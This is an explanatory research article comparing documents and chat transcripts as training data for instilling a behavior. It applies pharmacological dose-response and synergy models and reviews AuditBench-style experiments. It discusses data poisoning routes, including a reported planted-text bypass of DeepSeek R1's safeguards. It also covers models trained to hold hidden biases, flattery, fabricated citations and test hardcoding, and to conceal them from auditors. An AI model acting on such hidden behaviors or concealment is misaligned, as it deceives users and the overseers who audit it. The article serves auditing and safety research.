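# Descriptions and demonstrations as training data: comparing doses for the same behavior

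## Two ways to train a behavior into a model, and the comparison nobody has completed

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its behavior comes mostly from the text its developers train it on. Two kinds of training text can teach a model the same behavior. A *description* is a document about how an AI behaves. A *demonstration* is an example of the AI behaving that way, usually a chat transcript. Researchers use both, but nobody has worked out how many descriptions match a given number of demonstrations, or whether a mixture has a larger effect than one would expect from the effect of each alone.

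Take a subtle preference for one country's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained this into a set of test models, with Russia as the favored country, to measure how well auditing tools uncover hidden behavior. Here is an invented pair of training texts for the same kind of behavior, with an imaginary assistant, Tessel, and an imaginary country, Veldania. The description might read:

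> In policy discussions, the Tessel assistant leans slightly toward Veldania's interests. It presents both sides fairly, then treats the Veldanian position as the sensible default.

The demonstration is a short chat in which a user asks, "Should our government join the tariff on Veldanian steel?" and the assistant answers, "There is a case for it, but Veldania has offered talks and your builders would pay more, so waiting looks wiser."

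The description names the behavior but gives no example of it. The demonstration is an example, but someone who saw only that one reply might attribute it to a dislike of tariffs, because the reply doesn't name the behavior.

The terms "description" and "demonstration" go back at least to Meinke and Evans (2023), who set the two kinds of text against each other in *Tell, Don't Show*. For descriptions, *AuditBench* used accounts of fictional evaluations in which testers caught an assistant showing the behavior, and *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) used six styles, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and novel excerpts. A description can also contain a small demonstration, since a news article may quote an assistant's reply in full. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had many such examples in their own documents about AI systems that follow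 a set of rules. For one experiment, they replaced the documents that showed a model obeying two of the rules with the same number of tokens of plain description.

### The stages of training

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. In *pretraining*, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a base model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with a jumble of treaties and calendar facts. A model with chat training gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms,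 then stops.

That second manner comes from *post-training*. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on chat transcripts that contain good answers. Demonstrations are usually used at this stage. Developers then tune the model toward answers that people prefer, and reward it for answers that a program can check.

*Midtraining* comes between pretraining and posttraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the word has no standard definition and applies it to any phase between the two, generally one that uses more specialized text than pretraining. In the work on descriptions, it means only continued training on documents after pretraining and before any training on chat examples.

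The stages differ greatly in size. For the Olmo 3 family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining, plus a further stage on long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the family's post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. A thousand extra items would be a far smaller share of the pretraining data than of the chat data.

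Descriptions and demonstrations can each be used in either midtraining or fine-tuning. The Olmo 3 team deliberately put instruction data into its midtraining mix, while Sheshadri and colleagues trained their documents into a model that had already been through chat tuning. Researchers call the latter *synthetic document finetuning*, which means training on many machine-written documents that present a fact or a behavior as part of the world. An experiment that compares early documents with late transcripts therefore varies both the kind of text and when the model is trained on it.

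### What the model has to predict

Each training update shifts the model's weights to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the next token. Every token in an ordinary document counts toward the loss, but developers often exclude the user's words in a chat transcript because they want the model to learn to answer questions, not write them. Sheshadri and colleagues did this, computing loss only on the assistant's messages. The tokens that count toward the loss are the *loss-bearing tokens*.

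The Tessel pair shows why this matters for any comparison. The description has 27 words (used here in place of tokens), and all of them bear loss. The chat has 30 words, but only the assistant's 21 bear loss. The two doses are therefore equal in number of items, but the demonstration is larger by total length and the description is larger by loss-bearing length. Real documents often run to hundreds of words, which makes the gap much wider.

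A *dose* is the amount of one kind of training data, and it means little without a unit. Counting items makes sense for someone who has to write or plant the texts. Counting tokens more closely reflects what a developer pays for computing. The number of training steps, or updates to the model's weights, also matters because a developer can train on the same thousand items once or five times.

### Why a description can change behavior at all

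The effect of a demonstration is fairly easy to understand, because training raises the probability of a certain kind of reply to a certain kind of question, and users later ask questions of that kind. Training on a description instead raises the probability of sentences such as "Tessel leans toward Veldania", which no user has asked for. To affect an answer about steel tariffs, the model must use that statement even though the question doesn't mention it, connect a statement about "an AI like this" to its own conduct, and turn "leans slightly" into an actual sentence about steel.

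This is a case of what Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, calls out-of-context reasoning, in which a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning without the steps appearing anywhere in its context. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, built an early test of it with imaginary chatbots. Their training documents said that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot named Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. They then asked the model, in English, how Latent AI's assistant would reply to a question about the weather. The prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, so to answer in German the model had to combine two documents and act on them. Repeating one fixed sentence hundreds of times did not get their models to act on a description, even with the chatbot's name in the prompt, and they had to add many paraphrases. They also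 found that models could recite a description more easily than follow it.

Connecting the statement to oneself is a separate difficulty, which Berglund and colleagues explain with an example from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He knows this now, but he won't look for the pills until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. A model that has read a great deal about Tessel is in a similar position.

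Experimenters can supply the missing link between the model and the assistant described in its training documents. Sheshadri and colleagues began each test conversation by telling the model that it was PRISM-4, the assistant in their documents, without mentioning the behavior. Outside the laboratory, the link may be only partial. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, on documents about Claude's intended character. Afterwards, the models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

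All this suggests that one description should have less effect than one demonstration, but a set of demonstrations can show what the assistant did without showing why. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of chats in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. The preference fits a general liking for affordable things and a liking for American things equally well. A demonstration that fits two different motives equally well is an *ambiguous demonstration*. The reply about Veldanian steel is also ambiguous, because the assistant could favor Veldania or dislike tariffs, but a description can specify the motive in one sentence.

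This gives some reason to expect a mixture to do more than its parts, since the documents could supply the motive and the transcripts the habit of acting on it. But if the transcripts already cover the behavior thoroughly, the documents may add nothing.

### The two questions, stated exactly

E(*d*, *m*) is the change in the share of a model's replies that favor Veldania, from before to after training on *d* descriptions and *m* demonstrations. A researcher could measure it by asking the model several hundred policy questions each time.

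The *exchange rate* at a level of effect *e* compares the two kinds when each works alone. Let D(*e*) be the smallest number of descriptions for which E(*d*, 0) reaches *e*, and M(*e*) the smallest number of demonstrations for which E(0, *m*) reaches it. The exchange rate is then

R(*e*) = D(*e*) / M(*e*).

If 4,000 descriptions and 100 demonstrations each raised the share by ten percentage points (invented figures), the rate at ten points would be 40 descriptions per demonstration. The rate could easily be different at thirty points, because the two curves need not have the same shape. If the effect of descriptions levels off at twenty points, no number of them reaches thirty, so there is no rate at that level. A single figure such as "one transcript is worth 40 documents" is therefore incomplete without the level of effect. The rate also depends on the unit. If the documents are longer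 than the transcripts, the rate is higher in tokens than in items.

A mixture is *superadditive* if E(*d*, *m*) exceeds the value predicted from E(*d*, 0) and E(0, *m*). Making that prediction requires a stated rule for how the two effects would combine if they didn't interact. The obvious rule is addition. If the documents alone give four points and the transcripts alone give ten, addition predicts fourteen, so a mixture that gives twenty-five is superadditive. Other rules are defensible, and the same mixture can be superadditive under one rule but not another.

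Existing studies cover parts of this question. Baines and colleagues come closest, because they vary the amounts of both descriptions and demonstrations. But no published experiment has measured how a single behavior changes with the amount of each, and then compared mixtures of the two with those results.

### Who needs the answer

*Data poisoning* means placing text in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide it by training stage, and the stages differ mainly in how easily an attacker can reach the data. Anyone can put text on the public web and hope that a developer collects it for pretraining. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher who planted text in public code repositories and, by their account, gave DeepSeek R1 a way around its own safeguards. Post-training data is mostly private, so an attacker generally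 needs someone on the inside, although users' thumbs-up ratings can feed back into training. An outsider who posts text online has less control, since filters may discard the text or it may have no effect.

They worry most about a model with a sophisticated secret loyalty, one that schemes for an attacker across many situations and needs no trigger phrase. A slight but constant lean toward Veldania is much milder, and they think a consistent political bias is comparatively easy to find by asking enough political questions. They consider it unclear whether poisoning pretraining data could instil a sophisticated loyalty, because that may require more precise changes than such an indirect method can make.

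The exchange rate between descriptions and demonstrations affects how much an insider's access helps an attacker. An insider might slip a few hundred demonstrations into a chat dataset, while an outsider can publish as many descriptions of a named assistant as time and the data filters allow. If ten descriptions have the effect of one demonstration, the outsider needs only a few thousand pages and has little need for insider access. If it takes a hundred thousand, protecting the chat data is most of the defense, at least against this route. Without the rate, nobody can convert a published count of poisoned items from one kind of text to the other. An outsider can also post chat transcripts on the web, but a count from fine-tuning may not apply to them, because a developer who collects them for pretraining will normally train on the user's words as well as the assistant's.

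Developers with better intentions face the same question. Kutasov and colleagues describe Anthropic's use of both kinds of text: documents about the constitution that sets out Claude's intended character, stories about AIs that behave well, and transcripts in which Claude advises a user through an ethical dilemma. Good transcripts take work to produce; for the dilemmas, a model drafted and revised each user's request, wrote a reply, and then rewrote the reply using the relevant part of the constitution. A developer who knew how much of one kind of text has the same effect as a given amount of the other could decide whether the next million tokens should be documents or transcripts. But as Baines and colleagues point out, developers cannot demonstrate everything they want in every setting where a model will work. Where no transcript exists, they need to know how well descriptions work alone.

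## Theory: when two doses are equal, and when a mixture exceeds its parts

Pharmacologists have long studied how much of one drug matches a given amount of another, and whether two drugs together do more than one would expect from each alone. Most of what they have worked out applies directly to descriptions and demonstrations, as do some of their unsettled arguments.

### Dose-response curves and relative potency

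A dose-response curve shows the average effect at each dose. The two curves here are E(*d*, 0) for descriptions alone and E(0, *m*) for demonstrations alone. To draw the second, a researcher would train separate copies of one model on, say, 10, 30, 100 and 300 transcripts and measure the effect in each copy.

The usual curve for such data is S-shaped. Ritz, Baty and colleagues (2015), in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, describe a whole family of these, of which researchers use the log-logistic curve by far the most. For an effect that starts from zero, it is

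E(*x*) = *T* / (1 + (*H* / *x*)^*s*).

Here *x* is the dose, *T* is the level at which the curve flattens, and *H* is the dose that gives half of *T*. Pharmacologists call *H* the ED50, for the effective dose at 50%. The exponent *s* sets the steepness. Going from 10% to 90% of *T* takes 81 times the dose when *s* = 1 and 9 times when *s* = 2. A model in training may not follow this formula, but it is simple enough to work through by hand.

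Relative potency is an older name for the exchange rate R(*e*), the ratio of the doses that produce the same effect. People often quote it at the half-maximum doses, which is fine if both curves level off at the same height. But if descriptions level off at 20 points and demonstrations at 60, their half-maximum doses produce 10 and 30 points, so the ratio compares doses that have different effects. Ritz, Cedergreen and colleagues (2006), in *Relative potency in nonsimilar dose–response curves*, warn against this for herbicides and recommend treating relative potency as a function of the response level.

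### When a single exchange rate exists

Suppose that one number *k* really did convert demonstrations into descriptions at every level of effect. Then D(*e*) = *k* × M(*e*), and taking logarithms gives

log D(*e*) = log *k* + log M(*e*).

On a chart with a logarithmic dose axis, the description curve is therefore the demonstration curve moved sideways by log *k*. The converse also holds, so a single exchange rate exists if and only if the two curves are parallel, meaning that one is a sideways copy of the other. For log-logistic curves that start from zero, this requires the same maximum and the same steepness. *Additive Dose Response Models* gives an example with two curves that differ only in their half-maximum doses, 1 and 2, so matching the first compound's effect always takes twice the dose of the second. Sinzger, Vanhoefer and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of null models for combination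 drug therapy*, call the parallel case central but rare.

An invented example shows how much the rate can change. Each kind of data can raise the share of replies that favor Veldania by at most 60 percentage points. The demonstration curve has *H* = 100 and *s* = 1. The description curve is flatter, with *H* = 5,000 and *s* = 0.5.

| Effect (points) | Demonstrations needed | Descriptions needed | Exchange rate |
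|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,250 | 25 |
| 30 | 100 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 40 | 200 | 20,000 | 100 |

A researcher who tested only small doses would report that ten descriptions match one demonstration. Someone who used that ratio to match the effect of 200 demonstrations would write 2,000 descriptions and get 23 points instead of the expected 40.

Weed scientists face the same problem in practice because they care about both ends of the curve. Ritz and colleagues explain that the dose producing 10% of the full effect matters for whether a crop tolerates a herbicide, and the dose producing 90% matters for whether the weeds die. A rate measured at one end can be badly wrong at the other. Toxicologists often assume a constant rate anyway, and *Characterizing non-constant relative potency* (2011) warns that this can mislead policymakers as well as investigators. For training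 data, small effects take fewer resources to measure, but an attacker or a developer is more likely to want large ones.

### Rules for a mixture that does not interact

Pharmacologists call a superadditive mixture synergistic, and the claim under either name depends on the effect expected from the parts. Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker (2024), in *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, trace the difficulty of defining that expectation to Wilhelm Frei, who distinguished two meanings of "additive" more than a decade before Siegfried Loewe's better-known work of 1926. In the first, the doses add, so replacing a sixth of the dose of drug A with a sixth of the equally effective dose of drug B leaves the effect unchanged. In the second, the effects add. The two definitions agree if effect rises linearly with dose, which it seldom does.

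Four invented rates that fit the curves above illustrate this for Veldania. A model favors Veldania in 10% of its replies before training, 20% after 200 descriptions alone, 30% after 50 demonstrations alone, and 45% after both. Adding both gains to the starting rate gives 10 + 10 + 20 = 40%, so the mixture looks superadditive. But plain addition can't be right in general, since two doses that each add 60 points would take the rate to 130%.

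Loewe's rule adds doses. If 30 points takes either 5,000 descriptions or 100 demonstrations, then half of each, 2,500 descriptions and 50 demonstrations, should also give 30 points. Pharmacologists write the rule as *a*/*A* + *b*/*B* = 1, where *a* and *b* are the doses in the mixture, and *A* and *B* are the doses that would produce the same effect alone. For training data, the predicted effect is the *e* that solves

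*d* / D(*e*) + *m* / M(*e*) = 1.

On a chart with descriptions on one axis and demonstrations on the other, mixtures with the same predicted effect lie on a straight line called an isobole. A mixture is superadditive if it reaches that effect with smaller doses than those on the line. For 200 descriptions and 50 demonstrations, solving the equation gives a predicted effect of 21.8 points, or a rate of 31.8%.

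The main argument for this rule is the sham experiment, in which someone unknowingly combines a drug with itself. *What is synergy?* (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015) shows that Loewe's equation then correctly predicts the effect of the total dose. Rules based on effects can fail this test badly. Suppose the demonstration curve were steeper, with *s* = 3 and everything else the same. Fifty transcripts would give 6.7 points and a hundred would give 30. Anyone who added the effects of two batches of fifty would predict 13.3 points, find 30, and wrongly conclude that the two batches interact. The same error could easily occur with a mixture of documents and transcripts if the doses lay near the steep part of a curve.

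Loewe's rule needs both full curves, while plain addition needs only four rates. It also makes no prediction above the lower of the two maximum effects. If descriptions alone never get past 20 points, the rule can't be used to assess a mixture that reaches 35.

Converting the whole mixture into one kind of data gives a different prediction depending on which kind is chosen, because the exchange rate isn't constant. The 200 descriptions match 20 demonstrations, for a total of 70 demonstrations and a predicted gain of 24.7 points. If the 50 demonstrations are instead converted into 1,250 descriptions, the total is 1,450 descriptions and the predicted gain is 21.0 points. Sinzger and colleagues discuss this ambiguity in a method from Grabovsky and Tallarida, and favor a rule by David Hand that removes it. Hand's rule increases both doses together in tiny steps and adds the gain from each step.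 It gives 22.8 points here, and it still works when one curve levels off early.

Chester Bliss proposed a rule in 1939 for poisons that act independently. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* describes his example, an organism that dies from two compounds that may damage different vital systems. The fraction that survives both is the fraction that survives the first times the fraction that survives the second. Some replies favor Veldania even before training, so the version needed here corrects for the starting rate:

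1 − P(both) = (1 − P(descriptions)) × (1 − P(demonstrations)) / (1 − P(neither)).

With the invented rates, this is 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.622, so Bliss's rule predicts that 37.8% of replies will favor Veldania.

Additivity in log-odds works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each kind of training multiplies the starting odds by some factor, and the rule says that the mixture multiplies them by both factors:

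odds(both) = odds(descriptions) × odds(demonstrations) / odds(neither).

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, hence the name. Statisticians assume this form whenever they fit a logistic regression without an interaction term. It also matches how probability theory combines independent pieces of evidence, each of which multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio. Here the odds are 1/4 × 3/7 × 9, or 27/28, and the predicted rate is 49.1%.

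| Rule | Predicted rate for the mixture | An observed 45% is |
|---|---|---|
| Loewe additivity | 31.8% | superadditive |
| Bliss independence | 37.8% | superadditive |
| Plain addition | 40.0% | superadditive |
| Additivity in log-odds | 49.1% | less than predicted |

If the mixture had reached 35%, it would have been superadditive only under Loewe's rule. The gaps between the rules' predictions can be much larger for rare behaviors. If a model does something 1% of the time, and either kind of training alone raises that to 5%, then Bliss's rule predicts about 9% for the mixture and the log-odds rule predicts about 22%. An experimenter who saw 20% could report a strong interaction under Bliss's rule or none under the log-odds rule.

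Nyhoegen and colleagues think the mechanism should decide which rule applies. They point out that Loewe had in mind drugs that act at the same site and Bliss drugs that act at different sites, and they cite simulations of drug binding in which each rule succeeded in its own case. Tang and colleagues doubt that such reasoning is reliable when people know little about how the drugs work, and would use the rules only to find combinations to study further. Their caution seems right for training data, because nobody knows whether a document about Tessel and a transcript of Tessel change a model through the same mechanism.

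Pharmacologists did agree, at a 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, that anyone who claims synergy should name the rule they used. Tang and colleagues report that researchers have since tended to favor whichever rule predicts the smaller effect, which makes synergy easier to find. They propose calling synergy strong only when a combination's effect exceeds both the Loewe and Bliss predictions. The invented mixture meets that standard, but its effect is still smaller than the log-odds prediction.

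The rules agree in one case, when the descriptions have no effect by themselves. They all then predict that the mixture will do what the demonstrations do alone, so any gain beyond that is superadditive under every rule. (Loewe's rule gives this prediction if the dose of descriptions needed to produce the effect alone is treated as infinite.)

### Effective sample size

All these rules start from separate effects and predict a joint one. A measure from Bayesian statistics starts instead from the joint effect and asks how many demonstrations the description saved. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, adapted it to language models that receive a description and some demonstrations in a prompt. Give a predictor *n* demonstrations together with the description, and measure its average error. Then find *n**, the number of demonstrations that brings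 the same predictor to the same error without the description. The effective sample size is

ESS = *n** − *n*.

If ten demonstrations and a description do as well as thirty demonstrations, the description is worth twenty demonstrations. The value is negative when the description makes the predictor worse, and undefined when no number of demonstrations alone gets the error as low as the description and demonstrations do together.

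The same definition works for the Veldania curves if we match effects instead of errors. With no demonstrations, the 200 descriptions have the effect of 20 demonstrations, so their effective sample size is 20, and 200 / 20 again gives the exchange rate of 10. The mixture that reached 45% gained 35 points, which would take 140 demonstrations alone. Since the mixture contains 50 demonstrations, the same descriptions now have the effect of 90. If their effective sample size had stayed at 20, the mixture would have reached 34.7%, the result of converting everything into demonstrations. Effective sample size therefore tests for interaction relative to that conversion rule.

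Nguyen and colleagues analyzed a setting that can be solved exactly. The task is a hidden list of five numbers. A demonstration gives five random inputs and one output, which is the sum of each input times its hidden number, plus some noise. A description is a guess at the hidden numbers. Each number typically lies about 0.1 from its guess, compared with about 3.2 from zero when there is no description. The best possible predictor combines the description and the demonstrations exactly as probability theory requires, and the analysis uses that predictor.

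| Description | ESS before any demonstrations | ESS after 100 | Limit after very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and reliable | 106 | 103 | 99.9 |
| Reliable, covers three of the five numbers | 3.2 | 44.0 | 59.9 |
| Complete, with a 10% chance of being irrelevant | 4.7 | 83.5 | 89.9 |

The complete and reliable description has a precision, one divided by the squared error of the guess, of 1/0.1² = 100 for each number, so the total error across five numbers is 5/100, or 0.05. When little is known beforehand, *t* demonstrations alone leave an error of 5/(*t* − 6), so matching the description takes 106. The extra six are needed because random inputs measure some combinations of the hidden numbers better than others. As real demonstrations accumulate, they even out these differences, and the description's value in demonstrations falls toward 99.9, the precision it adds to what the predictor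 knew at the start. In this case the description and the demonstrations provide mostly the same information.

A description of only three of the five numbers has almost no value at first, because nearly all the error comes from the two it leaves out. Three demonstrations alone would leave the predictor with about as much error. But once demonstrations have allowed the predictor to estimate the missing two well, precise knowledge of the other three becomes useful. In the long run, the description is worth its added precision averaged over all five numbers, or three fifths of 99.9.

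The third description is as detailed as the first, but there is one chance in ten that it describes an unrelated task. Without demonstrations, the predictor can't detect this, and the formula gives an average error of about 9.5, compared with 50 for no description and 0.05 for a reliable one. More detail barely helps. When Nguyen and colleagues raised the precision from 1 to 100, the value of the description rose only from 4.1 demonstrations to 4.7. Demonstrations can show whether the description fits the task. Its value dips slightly to 4.6 after three demonstrations, then climbs to 6.7 after five and 18.5 after eight.

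A vague but reliable description can also be worth 4.7 demonstrations on its own. After 100 demonstrations, it is worth 0.45, while the detailed but doubtful one is worth 83.5. Adding demonstrations can therefore lower the value of one description and raise the value of another, even when the two have the same effect alone. No test of the descriptions by themselves would tell them apart.

The description's effect can shrink even as the effective sample size rises. Before any demonstrations, the description of three numbers cuts the error from 50 to about 20. After 100 demonstrations, by the approximate formula above, it cuts the error from about 0.053 to about 0.036. The description is worth 44 demonstrations by then because another 44 would also achieve very little. Adding up reductions in error would suggest that the description and the demonstrations overlap, even though the effective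 sample size grew more than tenfold. Numbers from a model that has nearly reached its top rate of Veldania-friendly replies could be equally misleading.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a version with descriptions in words. A company sorts messages into two folders by a rule that uses two of six properties, such as whether the message requests a payment or concerns travel. There are 60 possible rules. A broad note gives only one of the two properties, travel. It is worth nothing alone, because a quarter of the possible rules send any given message to the first folder, whether or not the predictor has the note. For the best possible predictor, the note is worth 1.4 when added to two sorted messages and 1.8 when added to four. Since it is worth nothing alone, this gain is superadditive under any of the rules for comparing a mixture with its parts. A specific note, which leaves only two possible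 rules, is worth 3.7 alone, 11.4 with two sorted messages and 14.8 with four.

### What carries over from prompts to training

These results give two reasons to expect descriptions and demonstrations to complement each other. First, a description can supply the motive that an ambiguous demonstration leaves open, and the demonstration can supply the phrasing. Second, if a model doesn't connect the documents about Tessel to itself, a few transcripts in which it behaves like Tessel might lead it to do so. The theory also predicts that a mixture should offer little advantage when the documents are complete and the model already applies them to itself.

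This theory describes an ideal predictor, which reads the description and the demonstrations together and draws the best possible conclusion. Real models do not always do this, even when both are in the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues asked six language models to estimate a hidden average from a few noisy numbers and a precise description. With reasoning on, four came close to the lowest possible error. With reasoning off, all five tested got less than a third of the value that an ideal predictor would get from the description. When the description had a stated 10% chance of being wrong, it was worth 5.0 demonstrations to the ideal predictor. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched that with reasoning, but reached only about 1 without it because they barely used the demonstrations to check the description.

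Training is even further from the ideal. No step in a weight update checks whether a document is about this model or whether a transcript supports the document, and neither text is in the prompt when a user later asks about tariffs. The theorems also cover only one description at a time, with a known precision and a known chance of being irrelevant. A training set might contain ten thousand overlapping documents, and nobody knows how to assign a precision or a chance of irrelevance to them. The jump from 4.7 to 83.5 is therefore a reason to run the experiment on trained models, but it isn't evidence about how that experiment would turn out.

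The definition of effective sample size needs none of these assumptions. It requires only the mixture's effect and a curve for demonstrations alone, both of which a researcher can measure on trained models. The curve must reach the mixture's effect and be steep enough to give a stable answer. In the message-sorting test, GPT-6 Sol without reasoning learned so slowly from examples that the specific note appeared to be worth 13.5 of them. That was more than for the ideal predictor, even though the model's error with the note was almost five times the ideal predictor's. In the same way, documents will look more valuable if a model learns poorly from transcripts.

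## Models taught the same behavior by documents or by transcripts, at one dose each

AuditBench comes close to a side-by-side trial in trained models, although Sheshadri and colleagues did not design it as one. They chose 14 behaviors, including the lean toward Russia, constant flattery, making up citations on AI safety, and hardcoding expected test answers into code. They trained each behavior into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, once with demonstrations and once with descriptions. They did the same with Qwen 3 14B, a smaller open model.

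### Two training sets for each behavior

For the demonstrations, they told a version of Claude Sonnet without the usual refusals to play PRISM-4 and show the behavior, while another model played the user. This produced 3,000 short chats per behavior. In some borderline scenarios, PRISM-4 might have had no reason to show the behavior, so probably somewhat fewer than 3,000 chats were true demonstrations. The same role-playing model also produced 3,000 chats on ordinary topics, so that the trained model would behave normally the rest of the time.

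For the descriptions, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a fictional account of researchers discovering the behavior in PRISM-4, along with about ten key facts about how it shows up. Claude 3.5 Haiku expanded these into 40,000 documents. Opus had instructions to spell out the behavior in every fact and make it "a bit more egregious", so the documents may describe a stronger behavior than the transcripts show.

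Sheshadri and colleagues used the same training settings for both. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed, with a rank (roughly, its capacity) of 64. They used a learning rate of 0.00002 and made one pass through the data, updating the weights after every eight items.

| | Demonstrations | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Items about the behavior | 3,000 chats | 40,000 documents |
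| Items on ordinary topics | 3,000 chats | none |
| Updates to the weights | 750 | 5,000 |
| Demonstrations added in a later stage | 1,000 | 1,000 |

### How strongly the models behaved

To score a Llama model, they generated 50 new scenarios meant to bring out the behavior, held a conversation with the model for each, and had a language model rate each conversation from 0 to 10. A 5 means the behavior is clearly present but not overwhelming. The model's score is the share of conversations rated 5 or higher, so a moderate but consistent behavior can score as high as an extreme one.

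Every AuditBench model scored above untrained Llama. Sheshadri and colleagues published the scores as a chart whose bars average all the training methods for each behavior, and they did not conclude whether documents or transcripts gave the stronger behavior. With 50 conversations per model, two models that score around 50% would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

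The scores also reflect a second stage of training. Many of the models admitted their behavior when asked, which made them poor stand-ins for a model that hides something, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained all of them to stop confessing. They used either ordinary fine-tuning on chats with the confessions edited out or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) on replies marked as good or bad. With two kinds of training data and two kinds of concealment training for each of 14 behaviors, there were 56 Llama models.

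Both methods of concealment training included 1,000 demonstrations to keep the models from losing the behavior. A "document" model in the final set has therefore trained on 40,000 descriptions and 1,000 demonstrations, and a "transcript" model on no descriptions and up to 4,000 demonstrations. In the earlier notation, the published comparison is between E(40,000, 1,000) and E(0, 4,000). A thousand demonstrations may be enough to produce much of the behavior without any documents.

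Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) report scores for the documents alone in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They used four of the AuditBench behaviors with the original training settings, and measured the models before any concealment training. A language model answered six yes-or-no questions about each of 200 replies, such as whether the reply was characteristic of the behavior. The score is the percentage of yes answers.

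They also trained the base model on the same documents and then added the resulting change in weights to the chat model, a method they call grafting.

| Average score over four behaviors | No documents | Documents trained into the chat model | Documents trained into the base model, then grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 |

Descriptions alone can produce a strong behavior. In Llama, however, the same documents raised the score by 47 points when used to train the chat model and by only 15 when used to train the base model. Any exchange rate between descriptions and demonstrations for Llama would therefore depend on which model was trained on the documents. The grafted model, whose documents went into the base model, had learned the content but acted on it less. It was about as confident as the other model that the invented company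 and assistant in the documents were real.

After concealment training with KTO, the gap between the two Llama versions shrank from 32 points to 2. Anyone who tested only the finished models would have concluded that the two ways of using documents worked equally well. Nutter and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations in the concealment training may have narrowed the gap. If so, the same demonstrations could easily have hidden a difference between AuditBench's document and transcript models.

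### Why 40,000 to 3,000 is not an exchange rate

Sheshadri and colleagues used 40,000 documents and 3,000 transcripts, or about 13 documents per transcript. That ratio may not be the rate, because the rate compares the smallest sufficient doses, and they had no reason to look for those.

Even if both kinds of model reached the same effect *e*, the experiment would show only that D(*e*) is at most 40,000 and M(*e*) is at most 3,000, which puts no useful limit on their ratio. If all 40,000 documents were necessary but 300 transcripts would have done as well as 3,000, the rate would be about 133 documents per transcript. If all 3,000 transcripts were necessary but 2,000 documents would have been enough, it would be two thirds.

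Plotting the behavior against dose, with one curve for documents and one for transcripts, would settle this, and other researchers could do it with the training data that Sheshadri and colleagues released. The figure of 13 is also based on counting items, and would be different if based on tokens.

### Equal behavior in unequal models

Two models can behave alike in the scenarios that matter and still differ in what they say about themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues asked each model 50 questions meant to draw out a confession, some with the first words of the answer already filled in. Before concealment training, transcript models confessed on about 9% of the questions and document models on about 51%. KTO training cut these rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively, in the models the researchers first released.

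The gap isn't surprising, since the documents state the behavior explicitly and a confession mostly repeats what they say. I would not have guessed from the training data how weakly the models learned another part of the documents.

The documents also said that PRISM-4 denies having the behavior, so a model that followed them fully would not have admitted to it. The documents covered the denial less than the behavior itself, which may be why training on them did not prevent admissions. The transcripts, by contrast, came from a model that was strictly instructed never to admit anything.

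Sheshadri and colleagues then had an automated investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, question each model and make ten guesses at its hidden behavior. Averaged over all the tools they tried, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document models with ordinary concealment training and 22.2% of runs on transcript models with KTO training.

Much of that difference depends on which tool the investigator uses. Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator identified 40.2% of the document models that had ordinary concealment training, against about 34% of the matching transcript models. The rate for those document models rose to 86.6% with a tool that gives the model many openings of plain text to continue outside the chat format. A model that has just trained on 40,000 reports about its own behavior is likely to produce similar reports when it continues plain text.

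Another tool almost removes the difference. *WaXup* (2026) presents a way to train an "introspector" that gets models to describe their hidden behavior. On models with ordinary concealment training, the introspector raised the success rate by 5.1 points (28% in relative terms) for transcript models and 3.7 points (19%) for document models, which implies final rates of about 23% for both.

Documents can also disturb a model's other beliefs. After training on them, Nutter and colleagues' Qwen model gave the fictional Tyrell Corporation a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%, and Harry Potter 55%, up from 1%. Its preferences between pairs of unrelated items also became much less decisive. Grafting reduced this damage, but in Llama it also taught the behavior less strongly. These tests compared ways of using documents, so they don't show whether transcripts would have done less harm.

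### Stating a trait and acting on it

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar comparison in Gemini 3 Flash, this time with traits a developer would want. The team used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write two kinds of training data from a list of these traits. The descriptions were forum threads, blog posts, emails and research papers about a world in which Gemini has the traits. The demonstrations were single exchanges in which a user brings a difficult problem and the assistant's advice reflects the traits without mentioning them.

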